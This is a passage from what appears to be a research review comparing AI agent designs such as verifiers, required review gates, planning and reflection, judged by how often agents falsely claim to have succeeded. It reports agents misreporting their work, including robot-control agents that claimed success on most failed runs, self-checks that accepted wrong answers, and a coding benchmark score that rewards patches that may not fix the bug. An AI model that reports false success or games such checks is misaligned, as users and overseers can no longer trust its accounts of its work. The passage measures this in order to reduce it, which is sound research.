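The same definition may explain why the verifier did so well. It was the same model that had done the work, and it was given only the start of each of the last eight messages and no database access. Advani's judges had much more information and could barely tell false claims from true ones. But a verifier can easily reject a run in which the agent says it couldn't help, and the 83 rejections probably include some of those. The verifier was also less accurate in a small airline test, where it rejected 7 of 17 correct results.

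Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for gates themselves in *Proof-or-Stop*. Their controller lets a coding task move on only with fresh evidence about the current version of the code. They compared it with two simpler loops, running each design 1,800 times with injected problems, and counted how often each one let through work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

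| Design | Bad results let through, out of 1,800 |
|---|---|
| Plain loop | 31 |
| Loop with an added reviewer | 14 |
| Loop in which the review is a required gate | 2 |

The last two designs used similar amounts of computing and both had a reviewer, so the drop from 14 to 2 isolates the effect of a gate better than Deng's comparison does. In the looser design, the agent could presumably finish even if the reviewer objected. But the experiment used only 24 tasks, so a few of them could account for much of the difference, and it tested only one family of models.

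Checking the result of an action before reporting it can also help. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes a test in which agents sometimes received a misleading report about whether an action had worked. Checking whether the requested change had happened reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The incorrect claims included false reports of failure as well as false claims of success. The check made no difference for a GPT model that was already cautious about what it reported.

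*RUIBench* (2026) reports results for retries without reflection in agents that control robots. With no extra help, 87.5% of failed runs ended in a claim of success. Telling the agent which actions had failed lowered this to 81.2%, and automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% without raising the success rate. These percentages would fit 14, 13 and 12 out of 16 failed runs, so each drop may reflect a single run.

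In the same benchmark, the agents already had evidence against most of their false claims. A fresh judge that saw only the last camera images each agent had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents usually made those claims without taking another look. Retrying failed actions doesn't help an agent whose actions all worked but didn't complete the task.

### Planning ahead or criticising afterwards

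A wrong result does less damage if the agent warns the user about it. Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* measured how often agents mentioned hidden problems in data they were preparing. In one example, each row of a file lists the members of the S&P 500 on one date as a single string of stock symbols. An agent that read only the first symbol in each row would produce a normal-looking table that followed one stock instead of the whole index.

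Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in a harness with four stages: plan, run, verify and resolve. If the verifier found a fault, the agent got corrections and tried again, so the harness combines fixed stages with a reflective retry loop. The share of relevant problems that the agent mentioned rose from 74% to 90%, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

Chen and Arifuzzaman then traced where the higher score came from.

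| Source of the change | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers with a harmless formatting error | +0.087 |
| Retrying after self-criticism | +0.011 |
| Tasks on which the harness did worse | −0.019 |

Planning accounted for 57% of the improvement and self-criticism for 6%. Almost half came from the harness accepting answers that the original program had rejected because of an extra layer of formatting, which is unrelated to planning or reflection.

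This breakdown covers the task score, not the warnings, so it doesn't prove that planning made the reports more candid. That effect is plausible because the agent can look for problems while it still has the data. The program that scored the warnings searched for key phrases, so it could detect whether the agent mentioned a problem but not whether the user would have understood it. Two weaker models did not benefit from the harness.

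Prewritten plans also raised task success in Zhang, Xu and Chen's study. In a separate set of runs, agents with a plan for the specific task succeeded 7 percentage points more often than agents given shuffled text of the same length. But a person wrote the plans, and there is no record of how much that person knew about the answers.

### Comparisons that mainly count completed tasks

In ReFlect, Huang also tested other designs on the same problems as the controllers. Reflexion scored 19.2%, ReAct 14.2% and Self-Refine 13.4%. Reflexion did about as well as the best controller that relied on the model to keep a detailed record, but worse than the one that used ordinary code for some of the problems.

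Those are success rates, so they don't show which design would have made fewer false claims of success. Huang also tested 24 ways for a model to check an answer, including some that used tools or a second model, and they accepted between 76% and 98% of the wrong answers. An agent that reported success whenever one of these checks passed would report most of its failures as successes. In an audit of 100 passages in which a model reflected on its work, 90 were formulaic statements that everything was on track.

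One of Huang's headline results is that the final version of ReFlect scores between 82% and 87% on SWE-bench, compared with 0% for a direct answer. That score measures only whether the patch has a valid format, changes a code file and contains valid Python, so a patch could get full marks without fixing the bug.

*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) compared a fixed workflow with reflective agents on the task of listing the datasets used in up to 50 research papers. The workflow produced 158 records, an agent that reflected using fixed rules produced 165, and an agent that also used a language model to reflect produced 168.

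Nobody checked the records against a complete list of correct answers, so the extra ones may be datasets that the workflow missed or mistakes that the agents added. The experiment therefore measures the amount of output, not how many records were correct or how often an agent made a false claim. The researchers also ran each system only once.

Reflection did leave a useful record of some failures. For one paper, the agent found no datasets, searched again with more of the text, still found none and stopped at its retry limit. A reader can see from the log why the paper has no records. The fixed workflow had no such step, so its empty results could mean either that the paper used no datasets or that the search had failed.

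### The price of an honest stop

Goal-Autopilot made the fewest false claims in Deng's experiment, but it also completed the fewest tasks. *LoopSkill* (2026) points out that a controller that rejected every request would never let bad work through, but would be useless. Whether fewer false claims justify fewer completed tasks depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with an unfinished task.

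Zhang, Xu and Chen put this into a formula. Compared with a minimal harness, the value of a more elaborate one is:

value = *V* × extra successes + *L* × false claims avoided − extra running cost

Here *V* is the value of a success, *L* is the loss from a false claim, and all quantities are averages per run. The researchers averaged over success values of $1, $5 and $20, on tasks in which the agent changes a customer's data. The prewritten plan was worth more than the final verifier when a false claim cost $2 ($1.97 per run, compared with $1.53), but far less when a false claim cost $200 ($35, compared with $97). Their figures imply that the two are worth the same when a false claim costs about $3.40.

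The formula doesn't penalize an agent for stopping and reporting that it hasn't finished the task. It also gives the verifier full credit for correct results that the verifier rejected, even though the user might never receive them.

Deng's counts can show how much the cost of a stop matters. Suppose that a reported success is worth $10, and that each run without a claim costs $1 because someone has to read the log and decide what to do. For simplicity, assume that underclaims cost the same as honest stops and that running the agent is free. The table shows the total value of each system's runs when a false claim costs $5 and when it costs $50.

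| | False claim costs $5 | False claim costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| StateFlow, all tasks | $1,121 | −$10,714 |
| Reflexion, all tasks | −$378 | −$4,203 |
| Goal-Autopilot, all tasks | −$210 | −$660 |
| Goal-Autopilot, trap tasks only | $560 | $335 |

If a false claim costs $5, StateFlow is the best choice for the full set of tasks, despite its 263 false claims. If it costs $50, running any of the three systems loses money. Goal-Autopilot loses less than the other two, mostly because it does less work.

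Goal-Autopilot's profit depends heavily on the cost of each stop, because 960 of its runs stopped without a claim. At $1 per stop, it would lose money on the full set even if false claims cost nothing. At 50 cents per stop, it would be the best of the three once a false claim cost more than $9.34, and it would stay profitable until a false claim cost $32. Clear explanations of why a run stopped could therefore be worth more than a slight reduction in false claims.

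The choice of tasks matters even more. On the trap tasks alone, if a stop again costs $1, Goal-Autopilot stays profitable until a false claim costs $117. StateFlow might do just as well, since it made only ten false claims on those tasks, but Deng doesn't say how many of the tasks it solved. A user who can predict which tasks an agent is likely to solve may gain more by choosing tasks well than by switching designs.

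Gates don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a harness that blocks a coding agent from committing to a step until it has gathered the relevant evidence, and tells it what is still missing. With GPT-5-mini, the full harness solved 68 of 100 tasks, and a version without the block solved 58. The block seems to have helped because the agent could go back and find the missing evidence, whereas Goal-Autopilot's auditor ended the run. These results count only solved tasks, so they don't show whether the agent also made fewer false claims.
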